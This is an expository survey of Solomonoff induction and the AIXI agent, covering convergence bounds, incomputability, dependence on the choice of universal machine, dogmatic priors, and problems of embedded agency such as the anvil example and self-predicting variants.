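Dominance also guarantees that on any sequence, whatever its source, the total surprisal of ξ exceeds that of a predictor with complexity K by at most K bits. Sterkenburg describes computable distributions as rival predictors rather than candidates for the truth. If some 1,000-bit program forecasts the weather well, ξ does nearly as well in the long run, even if no program could describe the weather exactly.

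Troiani and Murfet proved that, under some technical conditions, the total surprisal of M is at most a constant above that of any computable Bayesian model. If the model has adjustable parameters, not knowing their right values ordinarily adds about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter to its total surprisal over n observations. For a coin of unknown bias, that is about 5 bits after 1,000 tosses. M's total surprisal may also include a fixed number of bits for describing the model.

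### When the errors fall

The theorem limits the total error but does not limit when the errors occur. Consider a source that prints 0s for the first 2^40 steps and then the digits of π. It has a short program, so the total error is small. But nothing in the first trillion bits distinguishes it from a source that prints 0s forever, and the forecaster may make a run of large errors after a trillion good forecasts. Hutter notes that after a given number of observations, these bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

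For repeated independent trials, such as tosses of one biased coin, Hutter gives a bound on the expected error at step n that is proportional to K/n. For computable sources in general, he found only a weak bound on the error at a particular step.

The bound is also of little use when K is very large. For a source whose shortest description fills a gigabyte, it allows about 277 billion errors above 0.1. Other predictors share this weakness, since by a counting argument that Hutter cites, a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable for most sources. A predictor can do much better only if its designer already knows something about the source.

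The forecasts converge with probability 1, which allows exceptions. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2004) showed that for some versions of M, the forecasts fail to converge on certain sequences that are typical of μ by the standard definition of randomness. These exceptions have a combined probability of zero, so they matter more for the theory of randomness than for forecasting.

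### Why no program can compute M

A programmer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side. The computer runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, and so on. When a program prints x, the computer adds that program's weight to the estimate. The estimate never falls, and it converges to M(x). But a short program that hasn't printed x yet might do so after another trillion steps, or never. Deciding which would require solving the halting problem, so the programmer never knows how much weight is missing. Kolmogorov complexity has the same difficulty, except that the estimates approach it from above. The length of any program that has printed x and stopped is an upper limit on K(x), but a shorter program that is still running may do the same later.

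Forecasts are even harder to approximate than M, because each is a ratio of two values of M. The estimates of both values keep rising, so the ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that no program can approach the forecasts from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose such a program existed. We could print 1s until its estimate for another 1 passed 1/2, print a 0, and repeat this forever. This procedure is computable, so the forecasts should converge on the resulting sequence. But the true forecast gives a 1 a probability above 1/2 just before every 0, which is a contradiction. We can only compute a series of estimates that converges to the right forecast, with no guarantee that each estimate is better than the one before.

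No computable predictor has the same guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, aimed at Rudolf Carnap's logic of induction. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which each bit is one that the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

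The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule forecasts a 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The forecast starts at 1/2, and we choose 0 as the first bit. The probability of a 1 falls to 1/3, so we choose 1 next. The forecast returns to 1/2, and we choose 0 again. The resulting sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. This pattern is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

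Sterkenburg argues that being able to approximate M therefore helps less than it seems to. Anyone who needs a forecast today has to stop the computation at some point. If a fixed procedure decides when to stop, the whole method is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. This is a strong objection to M as a method an agent could carry out exactly, but not to M as an optimal standard. Solomonoff, in a remark Hutter quotes, called his prior "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems" even though it is incomputable.

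### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction forecasts a sequence that the forecaster cannot influence, such as the positions of the planets. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter extended it to cases where the forecaster's actions affect what happens next, as in chess, by combining it with sequential decision theory. He presented the result in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

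In cycle k of its exchange with the environment, AIXI outputs an action a_k and receives a percept, which consists of an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. Each hypothesis is now a program q that takes the actions as input and outputs the percepts. As before, a program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length. AIXI chooses

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

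The last sum covers every program q that would output the percepts o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m if it received the actions a_1 … a_m, where m is the final cycle. This sum is the weight of one complete history, just as M(x) is the weight of the string x. Only programs that reproduce AIXI's actual experience so far contribute to it. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come.

The rest of the formula works backwards from the end. For each possible last action, AIXI averages the total reward over the percepts that might follow, and it keeps the action with the highest average. It then does the same for each earlier action until it reaches the present. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter compared this alternation between averaging and maximizing to the minimax search of a game-playing program, which alternates between its own best move and its opponent's.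 AIXI averages where minimax would assume the opponent's best reply.

A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose two cycles remain, and only two programs, equally long, fit AIXI's experience. A safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs. An untried lever always gives 1 under one program and always gives 0 under the other. A single pull of the untried lever has an expected reward of only 0.5, and two pulls of the safe lever give a total of 1.2. But if AIXI pulls the untried lever first, it finds out which program is right. Half the time it gets 1 and pulls the same lever again, for a total of 2. Otherwise it gets 0 and switches to the safe lever, for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, so AIXI experiments. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, because the formula lets each later action depend on what AIXI has observed by then. A plan that fixed both pulls in advance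 would have an expected total of at most 1.2.

The decision depends on program length. If the favourable program were one bit longer, its probability would be 1/3 instead of 1/2, and experimenting would be worth only about 1.07. AIXI would then take the safe lever, though it would still experiment if four or more cycles were left. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so that choice affects what AIXI does in close cases.

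The current textbook, Hutter, Quarel and Catt's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), presents AIXI as the union of sequential decision theory, Bayesian inference and algorithmic information theory. Recent papers usually state it in the mixture form. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, defines AIXI as the optimal policy in an environment that is a weighted average of all the environments under consideration. These are the lower-semicomputable semimeasures over percepts, given the actions, and each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Many versions also replace the fixed final cycle with a discount that gives less weight to later rewards.

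### Guarantees for an agent that acts

An agent's mistake can be permanent, whereas a forecaster's mistake about one bit doesn't change the next bit. Legg explains this with an example of Hutter's in which an agent must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful rewards forever and the other to none, and the agent can't go back. An agent that already knows the environment picks the right door, but AIXI has to guess and learns which was better only after choosing. No agent could do well both in this environment and in one with the doors swapped, so no theorem could guarantee that AIXI will always match an agent that knows its environment.

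Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg points out that this establishes little, since many agents may be Pareto optimal and all of them could perform poorly. A stronger property is that an agent's performance eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start, which is possible only where an agent can recover from early mistakes. Hutter proved that if some general agent can achieve this across a set of environments, then an agent built like AIXI, but with a prior restricted to that set, achieves it too.

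Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on the simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, because its actions maximise the same average. That score is therefore only as meaningful as the weights, which come from the universal prior.

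## Whether the universal prior is the right standard

The convergence theorem shows that M does well by one measure of success, total prediction error, whenever the data come from a computable source. Anyone who calls M the right standard for prediction also has to defend the choice of sources and the weights that M gives them.

### The argument for M

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues for the universal prior in steps. The first premise is that any problem of induction, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, amounts to predicting how a sequence continues. The next premises are that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability and that Bayes' rule describes how to revise them. These premises leave open which hypotheses the agent should consider and how much weight each should have at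 the start.

Rathmanner and Hutter chose as hypotheses every source that a program can simulate, because every physical system we know of seems to be computable. They gave each source ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), which respects both Epicurus's principle and Ockham's razor. They concluded that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference.

We cannot give every hypothesis on an infinite list the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. With a finite list we can, but the result depends on how we describe the problem. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white balls, putting each one back. If every number of black draws from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, the probability that all the draws are black is 1/1,001. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, it is 2^(−1000).

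A similar difficulty arises with ravens. If all proportions of black ravens are equally likely, the probability that most ravens are black is 1/2. But someone who also distinguishes white ravens from coloured ones, and considers all mixtures of the three equally likely, gets 1/4. Distinguishing between kinds of non-black ravens should not lower the probability that most ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the universal prior approximately avoids both problems, which is an advantage over equal weights.

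Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, took a route that suits an optimal standard better, because it starts from demands on behaviour and says nothing about what happens inside the agent. Their agent has to choose a program for a given universal machine, and the program's output serves as its forecast. The reward depends on the chosen program and on the program that really produces the data. They imposed four principles:

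- Computability: the agent's forecast must be the output of a program.
- Rationality: its choices among bets must be consistent. For example, if it accepts each of two bets, it also accepts both together, and it never refuses a sure gain.
- Indifference: its initial choice depends only on the rewards and the lengths of the programs.
- Time consistency: an observation that agrees with the chosen program's output does not change the choice, as long as the rewards stay the same.

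Rationality implies that the agent acts as if it had assigned each program a probability. Computability supplies the list of programs, indifference fixes their initial probabilities, and time consistency leads to Bayes' rule. Together, these principles give Solomonoff induction. Sunehag and Hutter showed that all four are necessary. Without rationality, for instance, an agent could choose the same short program every time, whatever the stakes.

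The weak point in the argument for M is indifference, as their own example shows. A box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose a binary code uses its first digit to separate vegetables from fruit and a second digit to separate apples from oranges. Indifference at each digit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. With a code that has one letter for each object, indifference gives each object 1/3. A universal machine is also a code, so the four principles lead to M only after someone has chosen the machine.

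### How much the choice of machine matters

For prediction, the effect of this choice has a limit. Suppose machine V can run any program written for machine U once it has read an interpreter of c bits. Every source that has a program of n bits on U then has one of at most n + c bits on V, so for every string x

M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_U(x)

Taking logarithms shows that the total surprisal of M_V exceeds that of M_U by at most c bits, however long the sequence. The bound on the sum of squared errors rises by (c ln 2)/2.

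A prior biased towards one false hypothesis does little harm. For example, a machine could print a certain false almanac if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise behave like U. The almanac gets half the prior probability, but its first wrong entry eliminates it. Because the interpreter for U is one bit long, the forecaster's total surprisal is at most one bit more than with U.

But the constant c can also be as large as we like. A machine might run ordinary programs only after reading a particular password of a billion bits. The theorem still holds on this machine, but the bound allows hundreds of millions of additional large errors, so a forecaster could keep making them for its whole life. In the earlier example of 1, 3, 5, 7, one machine favours 9 as the next number, and another, with the more complicated formula built in, favours 33. With so little data, which forecast is optimal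 depends on the machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such machines are unnatural. They suggest calling a machine natural if a short interpreter for it exists on some agreed reference machine, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on one and that choosing the most natural candidate would be circular. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this circularity. Müller considered how likely each machine is to simulate each other machine, given the lengths of the interpreters, and looked for a stable distribution over all machines, but no such distribution exists.

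Their other, more practical reply is to put all existing scientific knowledge at the start of the sequence, so that later forecasts depend much less on the machine. This works well for practical tasks such as forecasting the weather, but it helps less with the original aim of setting a standard for a predictor that starts with no knowledge. M is better understood as a family of standards, one for each machine, whose forecasts converge as the data accumulate.

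### Whether M justifies Ockham's razor

Many writers suggest that Solomonoff's theory shows why scientists should prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructed the argument in two steps. Solomonoff's predictors give more probability to simpler continuations of the data, and a theorem shows that these predictors are reliable. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

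Sterkenburg rejects this conclusion because simplicity plays no essential part in the predictors' reliability. Each of Solomonoff's predictors is also a weighted average over all lower-semicomputable hypotheses, which Sterkenburg calls effective. A Bayesian average learns to predict any data source to which it gives positive weight, whatever the other weights are. The theorem therefore assumes that the source is effective and concludes that the predictor is reliable if the source is effective.

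We can check this with two hypotheses, A with a weight of 2^(−10) and B with a weight of 2^(−1000). A bound proved in Sterkenburg's more recent paper limits the average's total surprisal to 10 bits above A's and 1,000 bits above B's. Swapping the weights swaps the limits. With either prior, the average's predictions eventually approach those of whichever hypothesis is true. The prior that favours A gives the better guarantee if A is true, but the mathematics doesn't show that simple hypotheses are true more often.

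A defender can answer that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many programs have any given length, and the weights of an infinite list have to shrink towards zero, so sufficiently long programs must all get very little weight. This is correct, but it supports only a very weak version of Ockham's razor, because a prior could favour a thousand complicated hypotheses over every simple one and its weights could still shrink towards zero.

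David Hume's problem of induction raises the same issue more generally. Hume argued that we rely on the future resembling the past, and that we could support this only with more induction. Rathmanner and Hutter respond with a bound on future errors. After n observations x, the total error still to come is at most about

(K(μ | x) + K(n)) × ln 2

up to a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ given x. Suppose a source shows the same picture over and over, and describing the picture takes a million bits. Before the first showing, the bound is proportional to a million. After it, the source is just "repeat that picture", so the remaining error is small. If the source is about to do something unrelated to its past, K(μ | x) stays large and so does the bound.

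As Rathmanner and Hutter say, this bound does not assume that the future will resemble the past, but it also gives no reason to expect that it will. It shows how much a forecaster gains if the future does resemble the past, provided that the source is computable. That is enough for an optimal standard, since a standard can be optimal relative to a set of situations, but it does not solve Hume's problem.

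### A standard outside the set of possible methods

The assumption that nature is computable may be false. The statistician Mark Schervish joked that, as far as he knew, nature is not limited to what statisticians can compute. Sterkenburg considers whether we could instead assume that prediction methods are computable. Any method people can develop is plausibly computable, so a universal predictor might only have to do about as well as every computable predictor.

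The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way. He accepted that no method could succeed in every possible world, and hoped to show that induction succeeds wherever any method does. An average over all computable predictors nearly has this property, because its total surprisal exceeds each predictor's by at most a constant, whatever the source of the data.

But this average is not computable, so it isn't one of the methods that people could develop. A computable replacement wouldn't be universal, because Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern. Sterkenburg describes this as a conflict between two reasonable demands, that a universal method should learn every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable.

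Levin's leaky distributions were an attempt to avoid a diagonal argument from computability theory. No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every number. If one could, we could define g(n) as the nth function's value at n, plus 1. This g would be computable and would always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. A program can list all the computable functions if we include those whose programs run forever on some inputs. Then g is on the list too, without contradiction, because it gives no answer at its own position. Similarly, M belongs to the class of leaky distributions that it averages. But no program can approximate M's forecasts from below, so allowing leaky distributions does not produce a usable method.

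The philosopher Sven Neth combines this problem with the choice of machine to form a dilemma. Defenders of M answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that different machines eventually lead to the same forecasts, and the charge of incomputability by saying that M has computable approximations. But approximations based on different machines need not converge as the ideal versions do. For example, given any computable approximation A, Putnam's method constructs a sequence on which A never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. A second approximation, B, based on a machine with a short program for that sequence, may soon predict it almost perfectly, in which case the forecasts of A and B never converge.

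Rathmanner and Hutter defend M as a gold standard by comparing it with perfect chess and with the proof that anyone can solve a Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. The comparison supports M's status as an ideal, since people can judge a performance against an ideal they cannot reach. But a solver who takes 45 moves can tell that this is 25 more than the worst-case optimum, whereas nobody can calculate how far a forecast is from M's. M can therefore still serve as an ideal despite Neth's dilemma, but the dilemma removes a reason to trust methods merely because they approximate M.

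### Sources that no program can describe

Incomputable sources are a problem even for an ideal forecaster. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has discussed examples with a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. Suppose explorers find a box that appears to be one. After enough correct answers, a person might conclude that it really is an oracle, but M cannot, because none of its hypotheses gives positive probability to the box being right forever.

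M can still predict the box well. Suppose the explorers ask about programs in a fixed order, and consider the first million answers. A program can reproduce all of them from two numbers, one million and how many of the million programs stop. It runs the million programs side by side until that many have stopped, and marks the rest as never stopping. Each number takes about 20 bits, so M's total surprisal over the million answers is at most about 40 bits, plus some overhead for the rest of the program. Guessing by coin toss would give a million bits.

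Rathmanner and Hutter reply more generally that M does nearly as well as any computable predictor, even when the source is incomputable. For example, a coin's bias might be a number that no program can calculate. Laplace's rule is a short program that learns the bias anyway, and M's total surprisal exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a small constant. If human reasoning is computable, M can't do much worse than a person at predicting any sequence, including an oracle's answers.

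The reply applies to prediction but not to belief. The explorers might care whether the box is an oracle, for instance because they want to bet that all its future answers will be correct. An agent using M would refuse that bet at any odds. We could define a larger prior that includes everything a computer with a halting oracle could simulate, but a box that answers halting questions about such computers would cause the same problem. Computability is therefore a good limit for a standard of prediction, but we could keep enlarging the set of hypotheses in this way without ever reaching a largest one.

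### Why a bad prior does more harm to an agent that acts

A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so a false hypothesis that makes definite predictions eventually fails. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so if its prior makes an action look terrible, it may never take that action and never find out that the prior was wrong.

Leike and Hutter turned this into a theorem. Imagine an agent with two levers and rewards between 0 and 1. The left lever pays 0.3 on average, and the right lever would pay 1 every time. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments, and let ν be a hypothesis that agrees with ξ as long as the agent pulls the left lever, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after the first pull of the right one. Now mix the two:

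ξ′ = 0.5 ν + 0.05 ξ

The mixture is still a universal prior, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. The odds are 10 to 1 in favour of ν. Pulling the right lever is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Once the agent has some experience of the left lever, it expects about 0.3 from continuing to pull it, so it pulls left again.

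Pulling the left lever doesn't change the odds, because ν and ξ predict exactly the same results for it. After a million pulls, the odds are still 10 to 1, and the agent has learned exactly how much reward the left lever gives but nothing about the right one. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They proved that one exists for any computable policy, and that an agent with this prior follows the policy as long as ξ predicts that doing so will yield more than some small amount of reward chosen in advance, which is 0.1 in the example.

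The same distortion would hardly affect a forecaster. Since ξ′ is at least 0.05 times ξ on every history, a forecaster using ξ′ has a total surprisal at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, higher than one using ξ. Yet this change to the prior can make an agent permanently lose most of its possible reward. Leike and Hutter also give an example in which the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

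Another of their constructions makes all policies equally good. The agent has two possible actions at each step and cares only about its first m actions. Every program for its machine begins with m extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's kth action if the kth of these bits is 1. Because the extra bits are random, each action is as likely to be reversed as not, so every sequence of actions has the same expected result. This machine is much less natural than one with a dogmatic prior, since its interpreter for ordinary programs is m bits long.

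In 2012 *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. Three years later, Leike and Hutter concluded from the results above that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on this choice. If we measure intelligence with one machine, an AIXI built on another can score close to the minimum. On a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

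### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Legg doubted that AIXI's Pareto optimality establishes much. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

Every policy, even doing nothing, is Pareto optimal across the computable environments. If a policy were not Pareto optimal, some rival would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would then act differently after some finite history. But some environment first produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the original policy would, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if the policy is not, since a program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

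The proof works because, for any behaviour, the class of environments includes one that rewards it. To rank policies, a standard has to give such environments less weight than ordinary ones, and the weights again depend on the choice of machine.

Another standard requires an agent to do well eventually. No agent can eventually stay close to the best possible performance in every computable environment. A weaker requirement is that the agent's shortfall, averaged over time, approaches zero. AIXI does not meet this requirement, but Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration, meets it on any machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard either. An agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where all actions are equally bad, because it can then do no better. BayesExp also has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

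### Correcting the prior with recorded experience

Wyeth does not consider the dogmatic prior a serious defect in the theory. In his view, the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, and an agent that believes an action is disastrous is right not to try it. He suggests we could correct a poor prior by giving AIXI a long record of interactions before it starts to act.

This works immediately in the lever example. Suppose the record shows that someone else pulled the right lever once and received a reward of 1. The hypothesis ν gave that result a probability of zero, so its weight falls to zero and the agent can consider the right lever. The agent learns from a risk that it would have refused to take itself.

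However, Wyeth's suggestion cannot fix a prior that someone has designed with the record in mind. The theorem applies to any computable policy, including one that repeats every action in the record and then pulls the left lever forever. A dogmatic prior for that policy fits the whole record, because the threatened punishment only begins afterwards. On an ordinary machine, a hypothesis like this needs extra bits to specify when the threat begins, so a long and varied record should make most such threats unlikely. Wyeth's suggestion is therefore convincing for priors that are merely poor.

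### Probability that the prior leaves unassigned

Because M's hypotheses include leaky distributions, the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations add up to less than one. This is mostly a technical matter for a forecaster, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) showed in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability can change what an agent should do.

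Wyeth and Hutter wanted a version of AIXI that could pursue goals other than reward. This requires a utility for every possible history and some restrictions on the goals. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing it one step later is always better, so no policy is best. They excluded such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference. They then had to decide how to value a history that breaks off.

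On the usual interpretation, the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it could equally represent ignorance, as if a hypothesis made no further predictions. In their method, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and values each policy by the worst case, using a Choquet integral.

In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. An agent that always chooses the risky action receives the tth reward with probability 2^(−t). If the end of the interaction means death, that policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3,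 so the agent chooses the safe action.

If the end means ignorance, the agent must assume the worst rewards that could follow. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The risky policy then guarantees a total of at least 1 and may yield more. Its value is 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

When 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter proved that their method gives AIXI's usual values in that case. The interpretations differ again when rewards can be negative. An agent that expects to lose a point at every step gains by dying, but an ignorant agent that assumes the worst expects the losses to continue.

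Another reason to treat the missing probability as ignorance is mathematical convenience. A program can then approximate the resulting values from below under fairly general conditions, which is not always possible if the probability is treated as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore any hypothesis that has stopped making predictions and rescale the rest, but there seems to be no uniquely correct way to do this. Two agents with the same universal machine and the same rewards could therefore disagree about whether to take the risky action.

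## An agent that is part of the world it predicts

AIXI sits outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it, so none of its hypotheses describes damage to the computer that chooses its actions. It can expect its own death only in the sense that its percepts might stop. A real agent is a physical object, so its environment can heat, copy, inspect or crush it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, observes it only through the screen, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, is smaller than they are, and can improve or damage herself. If the world contains copies of her, it isn't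 clear which actions count as hers. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses takes AIXI's actions as an outside input, so none can represent those actions as depending on something in the world. The hypotheses are also all lower-semicomputable, but AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. The convergence theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and therefore guarantees nothing in a world that contains AIXI, or where two AIXI agents play against each other.

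### The anvil

Suppose a robot runs a close approximation of AIXI on a computer in its chest. Rob Bensinger and other critics have argued that the robot might drop an anvil on the computer to see what happens, since none of its hypotheses connect the computer with its later choices. Hutter was not worried, because people believed for centuries in a soul separate from the body and mostly kept themselves safe. But people can also learn that thinking is physical, for example when electrodes in the brain change someone's behaviour. Wyeth wanted to know whether AIXI could learn the same about its own thinking.

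The answer depends on how AIXI continues after actions that it would not have chosen, which its definition leaves open. Suppose AIXI chooses "lift", but engineers are holding a magnet near the computer and the command comes out as "drop". On the usual definition, the record shows the action "drop", followed by an observation of the arm dropping. The observation matches the recorded action, so AIXI learns nothing about magnets. Wyeth compares AIXI's situation to taking over the game controller from a friend who has been playing badly.

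In Wyeth's alternative, the agent ignores the recorded actions and recalculates the action it would have chosen at each step. It therefore pairs "lift" with the sight of the arm dropping, and the simplest explanation is that magnets interfere with its commands. Wyeth proved that this version deals optimally with any computable interference. It receives the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary AIXI whose environment includes the interference. After some harmless experiments with magnets, it should infer that an anvil would interfere permanently.

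*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) calls this version "hardened AIXI" and gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. An ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly, while the hardened version would learn to stay out.

This is a good answer to the anvil argument, but it requires engineers to provide safe lessons and the robot to see its own movements. It also assumes that the machine computes AIXI's choices exactly. A real machine only approximates them, perhaps more closely as it gains computing power. It could then mistake its own earlier errors for interference and conclude that it needs more computing power to prevent them. Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen.

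### An opponent who reads the code

Nate Soares imagined a negotiator who can inspect the agent's program and will make a deal only if the agent is running a certain program internally as a commitment. AIXI cannot choose to run that program, because it controls only its outputs.

Wyeth replied that AIXI has no code to read, so the argument must concern some approximation of it. He also pointed out that people have the same handicap. If a doctor would treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern, the patient usually couldn't produce that pattern at will. They could at best direct their attention by thinking certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggested giving an AIXI approximation a similar ability through a mental workspace. The approximation would choose which computations an outer system runs and observe their progress alongside its other percepts. Running the negotiator's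 program would then be an ordinary action.

A workspace would also help with Soares's Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could get all ten by cracking a code, but the calculation would heat its hardware, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects the heat. An agent that controls its computations can learn from experience which ones produce heat, and settle for one prize. Wyeth thinks the test is unfair to an agent without that control.

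The workspace moves the boundary inward but doesn't remove it, since an opponent could still read the program of the controller inside. The workspace may be enough to match human performance, which is all Wyeth claimed for it. But it isn't a theory of an agent like Emmy, who has no protected part.

### An agent that thinks its choices have no effect

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AIXI might understand the computer it runs on too well. Once it had learned enough physics, it would find that the computer's circuits explain everything its arm does. This explanation might be simpler than one in which an outside choice moves the arm and the circuits merely happen to match it. AIXI would then expect its choices to have no effect, and would base them on whatever bizarre hypotheses remained in which they did have one.

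Wyeth's main reply is that each of AIXI's programs receives the actions as input and does not have to predict them, so the hypothesis that the arm moves as the input specifies is a very simple explanation. In addition, any hypothesis on which choices make no difference adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it cancels out when AIXI compares actions.

How much a program gains from the free input depends on how well physics can predict the arm. Suppose a program needs 100 extra bits to specify where the input enters the physical world, and a rival program without an input predicts each movement from the circuits with a probability of 99%. The rival loses log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, at every movement, so the program with the input overtakes it after about 6,900 movements. Wyeth's reply is therefore strong for the ideal AIXI, whose choices no program can calculate in general.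 It is weaker for a machine that runs a deterministic approximation, because a physical simulation could predict that machine perfectly, so the program with the input would never make up the 100 bits. The cancellation argument doesn't help much, because Christiano was worried about the hypotheses that remain after the others cancel.

### Predicting one's own actions

An agent can also predict its own actions instead of taking them as given. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and plans using the resulting predictions.

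Joint AIXI applies evidential decision theory to one action at a time, so it treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: either the world is dangerous and the agent acts boldly with probability 0.1, or the world is safe and the agent acts boldly with probability 0.9. A bold action then raises the probability of a safe world from 0.5 to 0.9.

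Critics had usually assumed, without proof, that such a simple repair would fail. The likely problem is that joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so it may never learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They used a very simple test environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose.

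A person would soon learn this rule, but Wyeth and Hutter adapted a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that joint AIXI's predictor fails to settle on it for some incomputable sequences of actions. The probability it gives to the correct reward falls infinitely often below some fixed level that is less than 1. If that level were 0.9, the probability given to the whole sequence of rewards would be less than 0.35 after ten such drops and less than 0.00003 after a hundred. The usual AIXI prior avoids this because the rule is one of its hypotheses and keeps a fixed minimum weight whatever the actions are.

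The problem is the probability that leaky distributions leave unassigned. Suppose the predictor gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, leaving 0.39 unassigned. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 raises the first to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the rescaled predictor learns every deterministic environment in the usual class, even if an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the adversary's action sequences itself. The negative theorem therefore removes a guarantee, but does not show that the agent would behave badly.

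Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues had already proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts itself, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. AIXI searches through every possible plan, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and picks the best next action given that prediction. As it learns that it tends to pick good next actions, choosing the best next action works like planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

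Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI under certain conditions. One condition is that its policy is among its own hypotheses, though they did not construct a case where this holds. Another is that its predictions of its own behaviour are not far too pessimistic after actions it rarely takes.

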